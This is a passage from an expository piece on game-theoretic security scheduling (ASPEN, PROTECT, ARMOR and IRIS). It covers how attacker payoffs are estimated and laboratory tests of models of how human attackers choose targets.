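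How much this matters depends on the timetable. In tests with realistic data, Kiekintveld and colleagues found that even simple methods produced rosters whose coverage was close to the calculated odds. An agency can check its own timetable by generating many rosters and counting how often each flight has a marshal.

### How ASPEN builds rosters

ASPEN, the method that Jain, Kardeş and colleagues developed, works with complete rosters but generates only the useful ones. For each target that the attacker might choose, it goes through these steps:

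1. Start with a few rosters that the marshals could actually fly.
2. Find the best lottery over the rosters collected so far.
3. Use the result to calculate how much a little more coverage of each flight would help or hurt the defender.
4. Find the roster with the highest total value on that scale.
5. If this roster would improve the lottery, add it to the collection and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

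In the ring of five flights, for example, the collection might start with one roster that covers flights 1 to 4. The attacker would choose flight 5, so covering flight 5 is valuable, and the next roster includes it. That roster leaves out a different flight, and the process continues until all five rosters are in the lottery.

In step 4, ASPEN treats the marshals as a flow through a network. Each marshal enters at a base, passes through the flights of one tour and leaves at the other end, and at most one marshal can pass through each flight. Network flow algorithms can then find the most valuable roster without searching through every possible one. When no remaining roster would improve the lottery, the lottery is the best possible one for that target, and the marshals can fly every roster in it.

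ASPEN also saves time by skipping targets. It first solves an easier problem that ignores most of the restrictions on tours, which gives, for each target, an upper limit on the defender's payoff if that target is attacked. It then works through the targets from the highest limit down, and stops once its best result is at least as good as the next limit.

With 200 flights, ten marshals and 1,000 tours of five flights each, there can be as many as 2.6 × 10²³ rosters, but ASPEN generated only 941 of them on average. In some tests on out-and-back trips, which ERASER-C also solves correctly, ASPEN was six times faster than ERASER-C.

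Jain and colleagues wrote in 2010 that IRIS used ERASER-C. In a later overview, *Game Theory for Security*, Tambe, Jain and colleagues write that IRIS uses ASPEN to schedule thousands of flights a day. But *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) says the best exact method for air marshals can handle at most 200 flights, while an average of 3,500 international flights leave the United States each day. Both claims could be true if the service divides its flights into smaller groups and solves each one separately, though it would then miss rosters that combine flights from different groups. The 2017 paper proposes approximate methods for zero-sum games instead.

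### How PROTECT builds a boat patrol

A boat patrol resembles a tour, but the crew also has to decide what to do at each stop. The designers of PROTECT first treated every target in the port as a separate stop and let a patrol travel from any target to almost any other. Shieh and colleagues describe three problems with this. The model would have needed travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, it ignored that a crew can often watch several targets from one spot, and crews felt micromanaged.

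The designers then grouped nearby targets into patrol areas, of which Boston has nine. A patrol starts and ends at the base, follows a route through neighbouring areas, and must fit within a time limit. In each area, the crew carries out one of several activities. A longer activity gives the crew a better chance of catching an attacker but leaves less time for other areas.

In the model, each activity has an effectiveness between 0 and 1, which works like a coverage probability. Suppose a stopped attack on a target is worth 150 to the defender and an unopposed one is worth −50. If a patrol includes an activity at that target with an effectiveness of 0.5, she expects 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × (−50) = 50 from an attack there during the patrol. If such a patrol takes place on 40 percent of days and no other patrol visits the target, the target's overall coverage is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

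PROTECT shortens the list of possible patrols in two ways. It merges patrols that visit the same areas and have the same best activity in each, because the model treats them as equivalent. It then removes any patrol that another one matches or beats in every area. Shieh and colleagues illustrate this with six patrols in an example that has three areas and two activities, here called a short check and a long check. The base is in area 1.

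| Patrols | What counts in the model | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Areas 1, 2, 1, with only short checks | Short check in areas 1 and 2 | No |
| Areas 1, 2, 1, with a long check in area 1 on the way out, on the way back or both times | Long check in area 1, short check in area 2 | Yes |
| Areas 1, 3, 2, 1 or areas 1, 2, 3, 1, with only short checks | Short check in all three areas | Yes |

The computer can build the shortened list of patrols without first writing out every possible patrol. It starts with the largest number of areas that could fit into the time limit, such as ten areas when the limit is 100 minutes and the shortest activity takes ten minutes. For each combination of areas and activities, it checks whether the shortest possible route fits within the limit. It then repeats the check with fewer and fewer areas, stopping when dropping another area could no longer free up time for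 a better activity.

With patrols limited to 90 minutes, the full list took 540 MB of memory and 30 seconds, while the short list took 20 MB and 11 seconds. The full list could not handle much longer patrols in these tests, but a real patrol may last four hours.

PROTECT next calculates a probability for each entry on the short list, using a model of an attacker who does not always choose the best target. It then expands the entries back into full routes. If an entry has a probability of 30 percent and stands for three routes, each route gets 10 percent. The program draws a route at random using these probabilities, then draws a start time, with every time equally likely.

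Equal odds make the route as hard to guess as possible, but Shieh and colleagues acknowledge that how best to hinder surveillance remains an open question. The game doesn't include the time of day, so a patrol that reaches a ferry terminal at rush hour counts the same as one that arrives when the terminal is empty. To account for the difference, an agency would have to treat the terminal at different times of day as separate targets.

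### What happens when people change the schedule

The Coast Guard's objections changed the model before PROTECT went into use. The designers accepted patrol areas and replaced the simple choice between covered and uncovered with the list of activities, and the Coast Guard reconsidered why its crews did certain things at each stop. These changes were less risky than changes to a finished schedule because they came before the calculation, so the probabilities reflected them.

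ARMOR's users can force or forbid a checkpoint, and Tambe and colleagues give the example of forcing one when the governor is taking a flight. The effect of such a change depends on how it enters the schedule. In the four-target example, suppose the police need a guard at target 1 on one day in ten. If the attacker can't tell which day, the police can send guards to target 1 a little less often on other days, which keeps the overall odds the same and the defender's expected payoff at −0.5.

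Now suppose they make the change by hand after the draw. If neither guard is at target 1 on the chosen day, they move the guard from target 4 there. This lowers target 4's overall coverage from about 67 percent to 62 percent. An attacker who knows the new odds switches to target 4, and the defender expects to lose 5.1.

The attacker may also know about the governor's visit in advance. On that day, only one guard is left for the other three targets. Even if the police recalculate the probabilities for those targets, their expected payoff is at best −1.9 if the attacker strikes then.

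Tambe and colleagues warn that users' restrictions can lead to poor schedules or conflict so that no schedule satisfies them all. The deployed programs find the best schedule that meets every restriction, and officers may not realize how much a particular restriction reduces protection. The researchers want future software to show this reduction and help users decide which restrictions to relax.

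Choosing among random schedules also changes the odds. IRIS lets schedulers draw as many rosters as they like from the same probabilities. Suppose a flight should have a marshal one third of the time, but the scheduler always draws three rosters and picks one that covers this flight if any does. The flight will then have a marshal 19 times out of 27, or about 70 percent of the time. Since the number of marshals is fixed, other flights will probably have less protection than the software calculated. To keep the calculated odds, a scheduler has to accept the first roster or reject it only for reasons unrelated to where the marshals are.

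Some of the Coast Guard's questions could have led to changes of this kind. One user noticed that PROTECT kept sending boats to the same patrol area and suspected that the schedules weren't random. The designers found that the area was about ten times as valuable as those the boats rarely visited, so frequent visits were correct. Spreading the patrols more evenly would have left the valuable area underprotected.

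A user also asked why no patrol had started at 4:00 a.m. or 4:00 p.m. during a 60-day test. Shieh and colleagues explained that 60 random draws may well miss a few hours. If one patrol a day starts at a randomly chosen hour, any given hour has about an 8 percent chance of not coming up in 60 days, so on average about two of the 24 hours will be missing.

The designers responded by briefing non-specialists on probability and did not change the program. If the program had used every hour once before repeating any, a watcher who had recorded the first 23 start times would have known when the next patrol would begin.

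## Where do the attacker's payoffs come from, and what if they are wrong?

Experts estimated the attacker's payoffs for each agency, but nobody could check the estimates with actual terrorists. In the two-target game, the probability of patrolling each target depends only on these payoffs, and an error of less than a tenth in one of them can move the attack to the other target. Methods that guard against such errors all lower the defender's payoff when the original estimate was correct.

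### How the agencies got their numbers

At Los Angeles airport, experts supplied formulas for calculating payoffs from conditions such as passenger numbers, the cost of the buildings and the publicity an attacker would gain. The formulas are confidential. Jain and colleagues say only that the payoffs for a road depend on how likely a checkpoint is to stop an attacker there, how much damage he could do by that route, and how capable he is. ARMOR stores values for a wide range of conditions, so officers don't have to enter them every day.

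When officers raise a target's payoffs in response to intelligence, the effect on the schedule depends on whether they increase the defender's loss or the attacker's gain. In the two-target game, if the defender's loss from an unopposed attack on target 2 rises from 7 to 9, the best odds are still 5/11 for target 1 and 6/11, or about 55 percent, for target 2. If the attacker's gain from that attack rises from 2 to 3 instead, the patrol should go to target 2 on 58 percent of days. An officer who tells the software only that a target has become more important to the police may therefore see no change in the schedule.

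The air marshals had too many flights to score one by one. A test with a week of real data had 2,571 flights with four payoffs each, or 10,284 numbers. With IRIS, the service instead scores the attributes of flights, under a scheme that estimates terrorism risk from threat, vulnerability and consequence. IRIS then combines these scores into a value for each flight. That took 114 entries, and the number does not grow with the number of flights. The drawback is that errors no longer cancel out, because if the service misjudges the risk attached to one country, it misjudges every flight to that country in the same direction.

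The payoffs for the Coast Guard's patrols in Boston came from a company of risk analysts, who considered losses to the defender such as economic damage, deaths and injuries. Shieh and colleagues began with a zero-sum model, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so nobody had to estimate the attacker's aims separately.

### Attackers with aims of their own

Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, calls the zero-sum assumption unrealistic. Besides the damage, an attacker may care about a target's propaganda value and about how costly or difficult the attack would be. She cites the risk modeller Gordon Woo, who observed that if al-Qaeda wants an attack on America to inspire its supporters, people in the Middle East should be able to recognize the target. The Statue of Liberty or Sleeping Beauty Castle at Disneyland may therefore attract attackers more than the likely deaths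 and economic damage would suggest.

Keeney (2007), in *Modeling Values for Anti‐Terrorism Analysis*, proposes writing down the attacker's aims as carefully as the defender's. He outlines how to list and quantify the objectives of a terrorist organization and of the Department of Homeland Security. The analyst still has to infer the terrorists' objectives from outside the organization.

### What one wrong number does

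Suppose an agency has every payoff in the two-target game right except the attacker's gain from an unopposed attack on target 2, which it believes is 2. If the true gain is *g*, the attacker is indifferent between the targets when the patrol is at target 1 with probability 5/(9 + *g*), which is also the defender's best schedule. The agency sends the patrol to target 1 on 46 percent of days, slightly more than the formula gives for a gain of 2, and expects him to attack target 2. The table compares the agency's schedule with the best one.

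| True gain | Best share at target 1 | He then attacks | Defender expects | With 46% he attacks | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.6% | 1 | 1.44 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 2 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 45.5% | 2 | 2.27 | 2 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 41.7% | 2 | 2.92 | 2 | 2.18 |
| 4 | 38.5% | 2 | 3.46 | 2 | 2.18 |

The defender in this game would prefer an attack on target 2. It is safer to underestimate how much the attacker wants that target than to overestimate it. If he wants it more than the defender thinks, he still attacks it, and the defender only misses the chance to guard it better. If he wants it less, he may switch to target 1, where the patrol is less likely to be. He switches when his true gain from target 2 falls to about 1.87, and the defender's expected payoff then drops by more than two thirds.

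Experts have to judge accurately how the attacker's payoffs compare between targets, and between success and failure. They don't need to get the scale right. Doubling all the payoffs leaves the attacker's choice unchanged, because he only compares one target with another.

### Several types of attacker

ARMOR's model allows for several types of attacker, such as the terrorist group and the amateur in the earlier example. Suppose that in the two-target game, the group would gain 2 from an unopposed attack on target 2 and the amateur only 1, while all other payoffs, including the defender's, are the same for both.

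The defender can use the standard odds of 5/11 and 6/11, which draw only the group to target 2, or an even split, which draws both the group and the amateur there. If the attacker is the group with probability 20 percent and the amateur with probability 80 percent, the defender's expected payoff is 0.2 × 2.27 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.96 with the standard odds and 1.50 with the even split. If the probabilities are reversed, the standard odds give 1.95. The standard odds are better when the group's probability is above about 53 percent, so a rough estimate of that probability is often enough.

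The police can add a type when they learn of a new group, or change the probabilities as intelligence comes in. But someone has to supply a full set of payoffs for every type, and the calculation becomes much harder. Korzhyk and colleagues write that the known exact methods are practical only for small security games, because they list every possible action of each player. No fast method can guarantee even a good approximation unless P = NP, in which case fast exact methods would also exist.

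### Ranges and worst cases

An agency that can't put probabilities on the attacker's payoffs may still be able to give a range for them, and Sinha and colleagues mention two ways to use it. A maximin method chooses the schedule with the best worst case. A minimax regret method chooses the schedule that minimizes the largest possible gap between what the defender gets and what she would have got had she known the attacker's payoffs.

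Suppose the attacker's gain at target 2 could be anything from 1 to 3. The table shows the defender's expected payoff from each schedule if the true gain is 1, 2 or 3, assuming the attacker breaks ties in her favour.

| Schedule | Share at target 1 | Gain is 1 | Gain is 2 | Gain is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess of 2, with a margin | 46% | 0.68 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Minimax regret | about 48% | 0.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
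| Best worst case | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Zero-sum | 52% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

The even split guarantees 1.50 but gives up about a third of the payoff if the best guess was right. If the range extended below about 0.6, the maximin schedule from earlier sections would have the best worst case. That schedule puts the patrol at target 1 on 52 percent of days and is calculated without using the attacker's payoffs.

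Treating the game as zero-sum, with the attacker's payoffs set to the reverse of the defender's, gives the same 52 percent. The Coast Guard's zero-sum model was therefore more cautious than Bier's criticism might suggest. Shieh and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the attacker's payoffs in their Boston model, and the defender's expected payoff went up. If the attacker's aims differ from the ones the defender assumed, the difference can only help her, as an attacker's mistakes do in a zero-sum game. The model doesn't protect her against mistakes about her own losses.

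Whether an agency uses probabilities or ranges to describe the attacker's preferences can also determine which places get any protection. Bier's model uses a probability distribution and covers lasting investments in security, which the attacker can see. She finds that the defender should often leave the least valuable targets undefended, since protecting them uses money and may deflect an attack to a more important target. She criticizes a rule that guaranteed every American state 0.75 percent of federal terrorism preparedness grants. Nikoofal and Zhuang used ranges instead, and according to another paper, *Choosing what to protect*, their defender protects every target.

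Sinha and colleagues also describe methods that learn the best schedule by trying different ones against an attacker whose payoffs are unknown. These methods need repeated attacks, so they are a poor fit for terrorism.

### Forecasting the attack instead

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, set out a different approach that combines game theory with statistical risk analysis. Its supporters object to the usual assumption that payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them and each knows that the other does. Adding attacker types does not fully answer this objection, because the standard theory then assumes that both sides agree on the probability of each type. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider that assumption unrealistic when both sides are trying to conceal what they know.

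They would have the defender treat the attack as an uncertain event and forecast it:

1. Describe what she believes about the attacker's payoffs as a probability distribution.
2. Draw one set of payoffs from it and work out which target he would attack under a given schedule.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often he chooses each target.
4. Do the same for other schedules, and use the one with the highest expected payoff.

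In the two-target game, suppose she thinks every gain from 1 to 3 is equally likely. If the patrol is at target 1 on 46 percent of days, he attacks target 2 with probability 57 percent and her expected payoff is 1.53. At 48 percent, the probability rises to 79 percent and her expected payoff to 1.63. At 50 percent, he is certain to attack target 2, and her expected payoff falls to 1.50. Her best choice is about 48 percent. Her expected payoff now changes gradually instead of dropping suddenly, because she is uncertain exactly where he would switch.

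The attacker's choice is harder to forecast when he can't see the schedule, because it then depends on what he believes about the defender. Rios and Rios Insua illustrate this with a decision on whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over the United States. The attackers belong to one class with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. The defender imagines how the first class would analyse her decision, so she has to guess what they think she expects of them. She could continue this reasoning indefinitely, so she stops when she runs out of information and treats the remaining possibilities as equally likely.

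With their illustrative numbers, 10,000 simulated decisions give a 75 percent chance of an attempted hijacking. On a scale from 0 to 100, the defender scores 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them. Marshals remain the better choice if the chance of an attempt is above about 31 percent, so the forecast could be much too high without changing the decision. Errors in the forecast would probably matter more for a patrol schedule with many similar targets.

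### What the attacker does not need to know

A point Korzhyk and colleagues made about surveillance answers part of the objection. An attacker who has seen how likely each target is to be guarded can ignore the defender's payoffs, so only the defender needs to know the other side's payoffs.

Advocates of adversarial risk analysis accept this. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) also shows that the method gives the same answer as the game with attacker types when the attacker observes the defender's decision. In the two-target game, a game theorist who treated each gain from 1 to 3 as a separate, equally likely type would also choose about 48 percent.

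For a committed defender, then, the dispute is mostly about where the probabilities come from. Banks and colleagues see their contribution as a systematic way to build them, even for attackers who don't maximize anything. Their objection remains strong against an agency that relies on a single estimate of each payoff, and against models in which the attacker has not watched the defender. But they say every version of their method takes considerable effort.

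The game theorists' reply has an important exception. Rios and Rios Insua point out that an attacker may not know how vulnerable or important each site is, and may infer it from the defender's choices. If the Coast Guard starts visiting an obscure pier every day, he may conclude that something valuable is there. To interpret the patrols, he needs a theory of what the Coast Guard wants, and the Coast Guard has to guess that theory. The standard model avoids the problem by assuming that the attacker already knows what each target is worth to him.

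### Can anyone check the payoffs?

One partial check is whether a model can reproduce an expert's judgment. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, ask experts to rank targets by how attractive they are to terrorists, which is easier than giving numbers. The method works out how much weight the attacker would need to put on each attribute to produce that ranking. It includes an extra "unobserved" attribute for anything that matters to the attacker but the defender has not thought of.

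They tried this on ten large American urban areas with two hypothetical experts. When the model used only population and expected property loss, the unobserved attribute received 40 percent of the weight for the second expert, who had ranked Houston fourth and Philadelphia last. Adding air departures and bridge traffic reduced this to 18 percent. A large weight on the unobserved attribute is therefore a sign that the list of attributes is incomplete. But a model that matches an expert perfectly will also reproduce the expert's mistakes.

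Comparing the payoffs with the targets terrorists have attacked would be a better test, but Wang and Bier note that data on past attacks are relatively sparse. The attacks are also hard to interpret. If someone attacks target 1 in the two-target game, he may care less about target 2 than the agency assumed, or he may have underestimated how often the patrol visits target 1. An analyst would need to know what the attacker believed about the patrols to distinguish between these explanations.

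RAND's *Exploring Terrorist Targeting Preferences* (2007) starts from al-Qaeda's possible purposes, including coercing governments, damaging economies and rallying supporters. These would lead to different payoffs. For example, a famous monument would score highly if the aim was to rally supporters, and a container terminal if it was to damage the economy. The purpose may also change, so payoffs that fit every past attack could still be wrong about the next one. *Modeling State-Dependent Priorities of Malicious Agents* criticizes earlier research for treating terrorists' preferences as fixed, and offers a way to infer how their priorities shift over time.

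## Do people choose targets as the models predict?

In laboratory games, people tend to choose targets with high expected payoffs, but they often miss the best one, even when the screen shows the exact odds. Schedules that allowed for such mistakes usually earned the defender more than the standard schedule. The players were students, online workers and intelligence officers, so how far the results apply to terrorists is a matter of judgment.

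Most of these experiments use a game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Three guards protect eight doors, and the volunteer picks one door to break into. He gains points if the door is unguarded and loses points if it is guarded, and his points count towards his pay.

### Guessing the odds from a few observations

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, started from a finding in psychology. People who know nothing about a set of possibilities tend to treat them all as equally likely, and they are slow to abandon that assumption when evidence arrives. The researchers built this tendency, called anchoring, into a scheduling method named COBRA. It assumes that the attacker mixes even odds with the true ones:

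**perceived probability = α × (even odds) + (1 − α) × (true probability).**

The value of α ranges from 0, for an attacker who sees the odds correctly, to 1, for one who has learned nothing about them. COBRA also allows for careless choices, as Gan and colleagues later did. It assumes that the attacker may choose any target whose value to him is within ε of the best, and it plans for the one that is worst for the defender.

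In the two-target game, suppose the attacker's α is one half. If the patrol is at target 1 on 41 percent of days, he believes the figure is about 45.5 percent, which makes him indifferent between the targets. The defender can therefore guard target 2 on 59 percent of days and still draw the attack there, which raises her expected payoff from 2.27 to 3.05. But if he sees the odds correctly, he attacks target 1 and her expected payoff is 0.27.

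Pita and his co-authors tested COBRA on 218 people, mostly engineering students at the University of Southern California, who played 2,960 games. Rewards ran from 1 to 10 points and penalties from −10 to −1. Each point was worth 15 cents on top of a base payment of eight dollars. The players saw both sides' payoffs. Before choosing a door, they watched the guards for 0, 5 or 20 rounds, or saw the exact probability that each door had a guard.

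The researchers used four sets of payoffs. They picked three because small mistakes by the attacker would hurt a defender who used the standard schedule. The fourth was zero-sum.

In games with the first set, where players saw the exact probabilities on screen, the standard schedule should have earned the defender 0.39 per game but earned −2.19. A version of COBRA earned −0.33. Even the maximin schedule, which ignores the attacker's aims, would have guaranteed −1.63. Only one player in eight attacked the door that the standard solution predicted. Some of the others may have chosen equally well, because that solution tends to give several doors the same expected payoff for the attacker.

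Players who had not watched the guards behaved much as if every door were equally protected. In all four sets of payoffs, the defender did best by assuming α = 1, and in the second set this raised her average from −1.46 to 0.70. The theory of simultaneous games assumes that players use the guards' payoffs to work out which doors are likely to be protected. These players could have done so, but even coverage better described what they expected. A schedule that exploits this is risky because it puts the guards on the few doors that look best to an uninformed attacker and leaves the rest open to anyone who has watched.

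The results for players who saw the exact probabilities are harder to explain. They had no need to guess, so α = 0 should have worked best, but an intermediate value did better in the three sets that were not zero-sum. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle to compare doors when the guards' time is spread over many of them. If so, α did not measure anchoring for these players, and COBRA succeeded because its schedules were easier to read.

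In the third set of payoffs, the standard schedule did significantly better than every rival, including COBRA, when players saw the exact probabilities. The researchers then tested COBRA with α = 0.5 on 40 new players, and it earned −1.35, against −1.50 for the standard schedule. In the zero-sum set, no schedule beat the standard one once players had watched 20 rounds or seen the exact probabilities.

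### Better targets more often

COBRA treats every target within its margin alike and ignores the rest. Quantal response, a model from behavioural economics, is more gradual. If *U*ᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from target *i*, then

**probability of attacking target *i* = e^(λ*U*ᵢ) ÷ (the sum of e^(λ*U*ⱼ) over all targets *j*).**

The parameter λ measures how closely the attacker follows his expected payoffs. At λ = 0, he is equally likely to choose any target. As λ rises towards infinity, he approaches full rationality, always choosing the target with the highest expected payoff. In between, he is e^λ times as likely to choose a target as one whose expected payoff is a point lower, which is about 2.1 times for λ = 0.76, 4.5 times for λ = 1.5 and 55 times for λ = 4.

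Unlike in the standard model, the scale of the payoffs matters, because doubling all the attacker's payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ. An agency can't use a value of λ from an experiment unless its own payoffs are on a similar scale.

In the two-target game, a quantal responder who faces the standard odds of 5/11 and 6/11 is indifferent, so he attacks each target half the time. The defender then expects 16/11 (about 1.45) instead of 25/11 (about 2.27). This is true for every finite λ, so the defender loses the benefit of favourable tie-breaking even if the attacker is almost perfectly rational. The table shows how much the defender could gain by planning for the right λ.

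| λ | Best share at target 1 | He attacks target 1 | Defender expects | With 5/11 at target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 3.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 42.1% | 55% | 1.49 | 1.45 |
| 1.5 | 46.6% | 45% | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 47.6% | 28% | 1.60 | 1.45 |

Against a purely random attacker, the defender should always guard target 2, where a patrol is worth more to her. For the other values of λ, she gains little from knowing it. The gain can be much larger with eight targets, where the standard schedule may leave some targets almost unprotected because a rational attacker would never choose them.

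*Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) compared quantal response with prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of choice under risk. According to prospect theory, people overestimate small probabilities, underestimate large ones, and feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain.

The researchers recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one of their games, gate 1 has a guard with probability 0.59, a reward of 8 and a penalty of −3, so its expected payoff is 1.51. With the usual parameters of prospect theory, however, winning 8 feels like 6.2 and losing 3 feels like −5.9. If the player uses the stated probabilities unchanged, the gate is worth −0.93 to him, and he will prefer one with a smaller penalty.

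Both models described the players better than full rationality did. Yang reported in *Designing Better Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* that the schedule based on quantal response earned significantly more than COBRA or the schedule based on prospect theory. The researchers estimated λ at 0.76 from the players' choices. In a longer version of the study, *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), they added an extra attraction to the least protected gate, because people seem drawn to where they are most likely to succeed. This improved the schedule in some games.

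### Planning without a model of the attacker

An agency with no record of attacks has no data for estimating λ. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, proposes a method called MATCH that does not need it. MATCH assumes that the attacker will probably pick his best target, but it limits the defender's loss if he doesn't. She can lose at most β times what he loses by choosing a worse target. If his choice is only slightly worse for him, she therefore loses little, whereas under the standard schedule she could lose a lot.

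In the two-target game with β = 1, MATCH gives the even split. The attacker's expected payoff is then 0.5 from target 2 and 0 from target 1. If he chooses target 1, he loses half a point, and the defender's expected payoff also falls by half a point, from 1.5 to 1.

| β | Share at target 1 | Defender expects if he attacks 2 | Defender expects if he attacks 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
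| 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 48.9% | 1.68 | 0.91 |
| Very large | 45.5% | 2.27 | 0.64 |

At β = 0 the method gives the maximin schedule, and as β grows it approaches the standard one.

The 2012 test of MATCH used 104 sets of payoffs, while earlier experiments had used at most ten. In the test, 363 online workers played 8,823 games. They saw the exact probabilities and both sides' payoffs, had unlimited time, and could earn 15 cents a point on a sample of their games. To remove careless players, the researchers included two games in which one gate was obviously best and excluded anyone who didn't choose it.

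In 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH with β = 1 did significantly better than the quantal response schedule in 42 and significantly worse in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52. In four sets from the earlier study, it did better in two and showed no clear difference in the other two.

The researchers also checked whether quantal response had predicted the players' choices, and a statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 sets. This is a poor record, because a test with only 25 to 42 players per set mostly catches large errors.

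The earlier results might have been due to a badly chosen λ, so Pita and colleagues re-estimated it separately for each of 15 games that MATCH had won. The new values ranged from 0.01, which is practically random choice, to 1.39. The researchers then had 41 people play against schedules based on these values. MATCH was still significantly better in eight games and never significantly worse, and the test rejected the predictions in all 15.

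Quantal response had already done badly in these games, so the results show it at its worst. But the spread of estimates is troubling for any agency that wants to use a single value of λ. If λ changes this much when people from the same pool play for different payoffs, it doesn't measure a stable trait of the attacker.

### What people look at

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that the trouble lay in the expected payoff. To calculate it, a player has to multiply the reward and the penalty by their probabilities for each of eight gates. He may instead look at the three numbers and weigh them roughly. Their model, subjective utility quantal response or SUQR, keeps the quantal response formula but replaces the expected payoff with

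**w₁ × (coverage) + w₂ × (reward) + w₃ × (penalty).**

The choices of 33 players in ten games gave weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty (with λ set to 1, since the weights already determine how strongly the attacker responds). Ten more percentage points of coverage cut the odds of choosing a gate by about 63 percent. One more point of reward raised the odds by 45 percent, and a penalty one point milder raised them by 16 percent.

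Taken literally, this is an odd way to choose, because a higher reward makes a gate more attractive even if it always has a guard and an attacker could never win the reward. But in a test on 100 other sets of payoffs, SUQR fitted the players' choices in 51 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for ordinary quantal response. Adding the guards' payoffs to SUQR as two more factors didn't help.

With these weights, an attacker in the two-target game who faces coverage of 5/11 and 6/11 is no longer indifferent between the targets. He attacks target 1 77 percent of the time because it has the larger reward and less protection, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 1.02. Covering each target half the time raises her expected payoff to 1.21, about the best she can do. The weights come from games with eight targets, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

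Nguyen and colleagues then compared schedules based on SUQR with MATCH at β = 1. For each comparison, they chose 22 sets of payoffs for which the competing methods gave different schedules. In all, 547 people played 11,102 games. The table counts the payoff sets in which one schedule was significantly better.

| Players | Targets and guards | SUQR better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
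| Online workers | 8 and 3 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts | 8 and 3 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, original weights | 24 and 9 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, new weights | 24 and 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The weights changed when the game grew to 24 targets, and re-estimating them improved the schedule. An agency with no data on its own attackers could not make this improvement.

MATCH became much more competitive when the researchers gave it the same three weights and used SUQR to tune β. Against the eight-target schedules, this version lost five sets, won three and drew 14. Most of SUQR's advantage therefore seems to come from better describing what players look at, rather than from predicting how often they choose each gate.

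*Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, a later laboratory study of simulated street crime, confirmed that people do not weigh probabilities in proportion to their size, but the pattern it found contradicted the one prospect theory predicts. A combination of prospect theory and SUQR predicted participants' choices better than SUQR alone.

### How PROTECT chose its value of λ

PROTECT uses ordinary quantal response. Shieh and colleagues, who designed it, had no attacks on Boston harbour from which to estimate λ, so they asked Coast Guard experts how an attacker might behave. The experts ruled out both a random attacker and a fully rational one. The designers settled on a range for λ from 0.5 to 4. With the Boston payoffs, an attacker with λ = 4 almost always chooses the best target.

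Shieh and colleagues then tried different values of λ within the range. For each, they calculated the best schedule and its average payoff against attackers from across the range. The schedule for λ = 1.5 had the highest average. The value 1.5 is therefore a compromise between the attackers the experts thought plausible, and they left finding a better way to choose λ to future work.

They compared this schedule, designed for λ = 1.5, with the standard one in simulations where the attacker's λ ranged from 0 to 6, and it did better over most of that range. They then added three kinds of error, averaging over 200 random samples for each.

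- **Observation:** the attacker misjudged the coverage of each target by up to 10 or 20 percentage points. PROTECT's schedule did better than before, while the standard schedule did the same or slightly worse.
- **Execution:** the actual coverage differed from the plan by up to 10 or 20 points. PROTECT's schedule was ahead at every value of λ they tried.
- **Payoffs:** PROTECT's schedule stayed ahead when the attacker's payoffs contained random errors, which, as mentioned earlier, help the defender.

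Execution errors hurt the standard schedule more than PROTECT's because, in a zero-sum game, the standard schedule leaves several targets tied as the worst for the defender. If crews miss some patrols at random, at least one of those targets will probably get less protection than planned, and the attacker is likely to find it. PROTECT's schedule usually has a single worst target, so a random error is less likely to affect that target.

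All of these simulations assume that the attacker chooses his target by the quantal response formula. They can therefore show only that PROTECT's schedule works well against such an attacker, not whether real attackers choose this way. The Coast Guard's own evaluation in port, which the next section covers, is separate evidence.

In the zero-sum version of the two-target game, the standard schedule guards target 1 on 52 percent of days and earns the defender 1.16 whatever the attacker does. If his λ is 1.5, guarding target 1 on 51 percent of days earns her 1.18, but against a fully rational attacker it earns her only 1.08. By switching, she gives up the guaranteed 1.16 and risks losing 0.08 to gain 0.02, which makes sense only if she is fairly confident that he makes mistakes. The possible gain in Boston was larger, but the same trade-off applies.

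### Are paid volunteers a guide to terrorists?

A volunteer who picks a gate for 15 cents a point has little reason to think hard, whereas members of a terrorist group may spend months discussing a plan and risk their lives on it. If many of the volunteers' errors are slips in mental arithmetic, a group that used a spreadsheet would avoid them. Pita and colleagues suggested in 2010 that allowing for human error might improve security at Los Angeles airport, but their evidence came from mistakes made by engineering students.

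Nguyen and colleagues tested 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. These experts earned more than the online workers in 34 of 44 games, though the difference was statistically significant in only nine. In the ordinary quantal response model, λ was 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the workers. At those values, an expert is about 2.5 times as likely to choose a gate as to choose one with an expected payoff one point lower, and a worker is about 2.2 times as likely. Neither group came close to always choosing the best gate.

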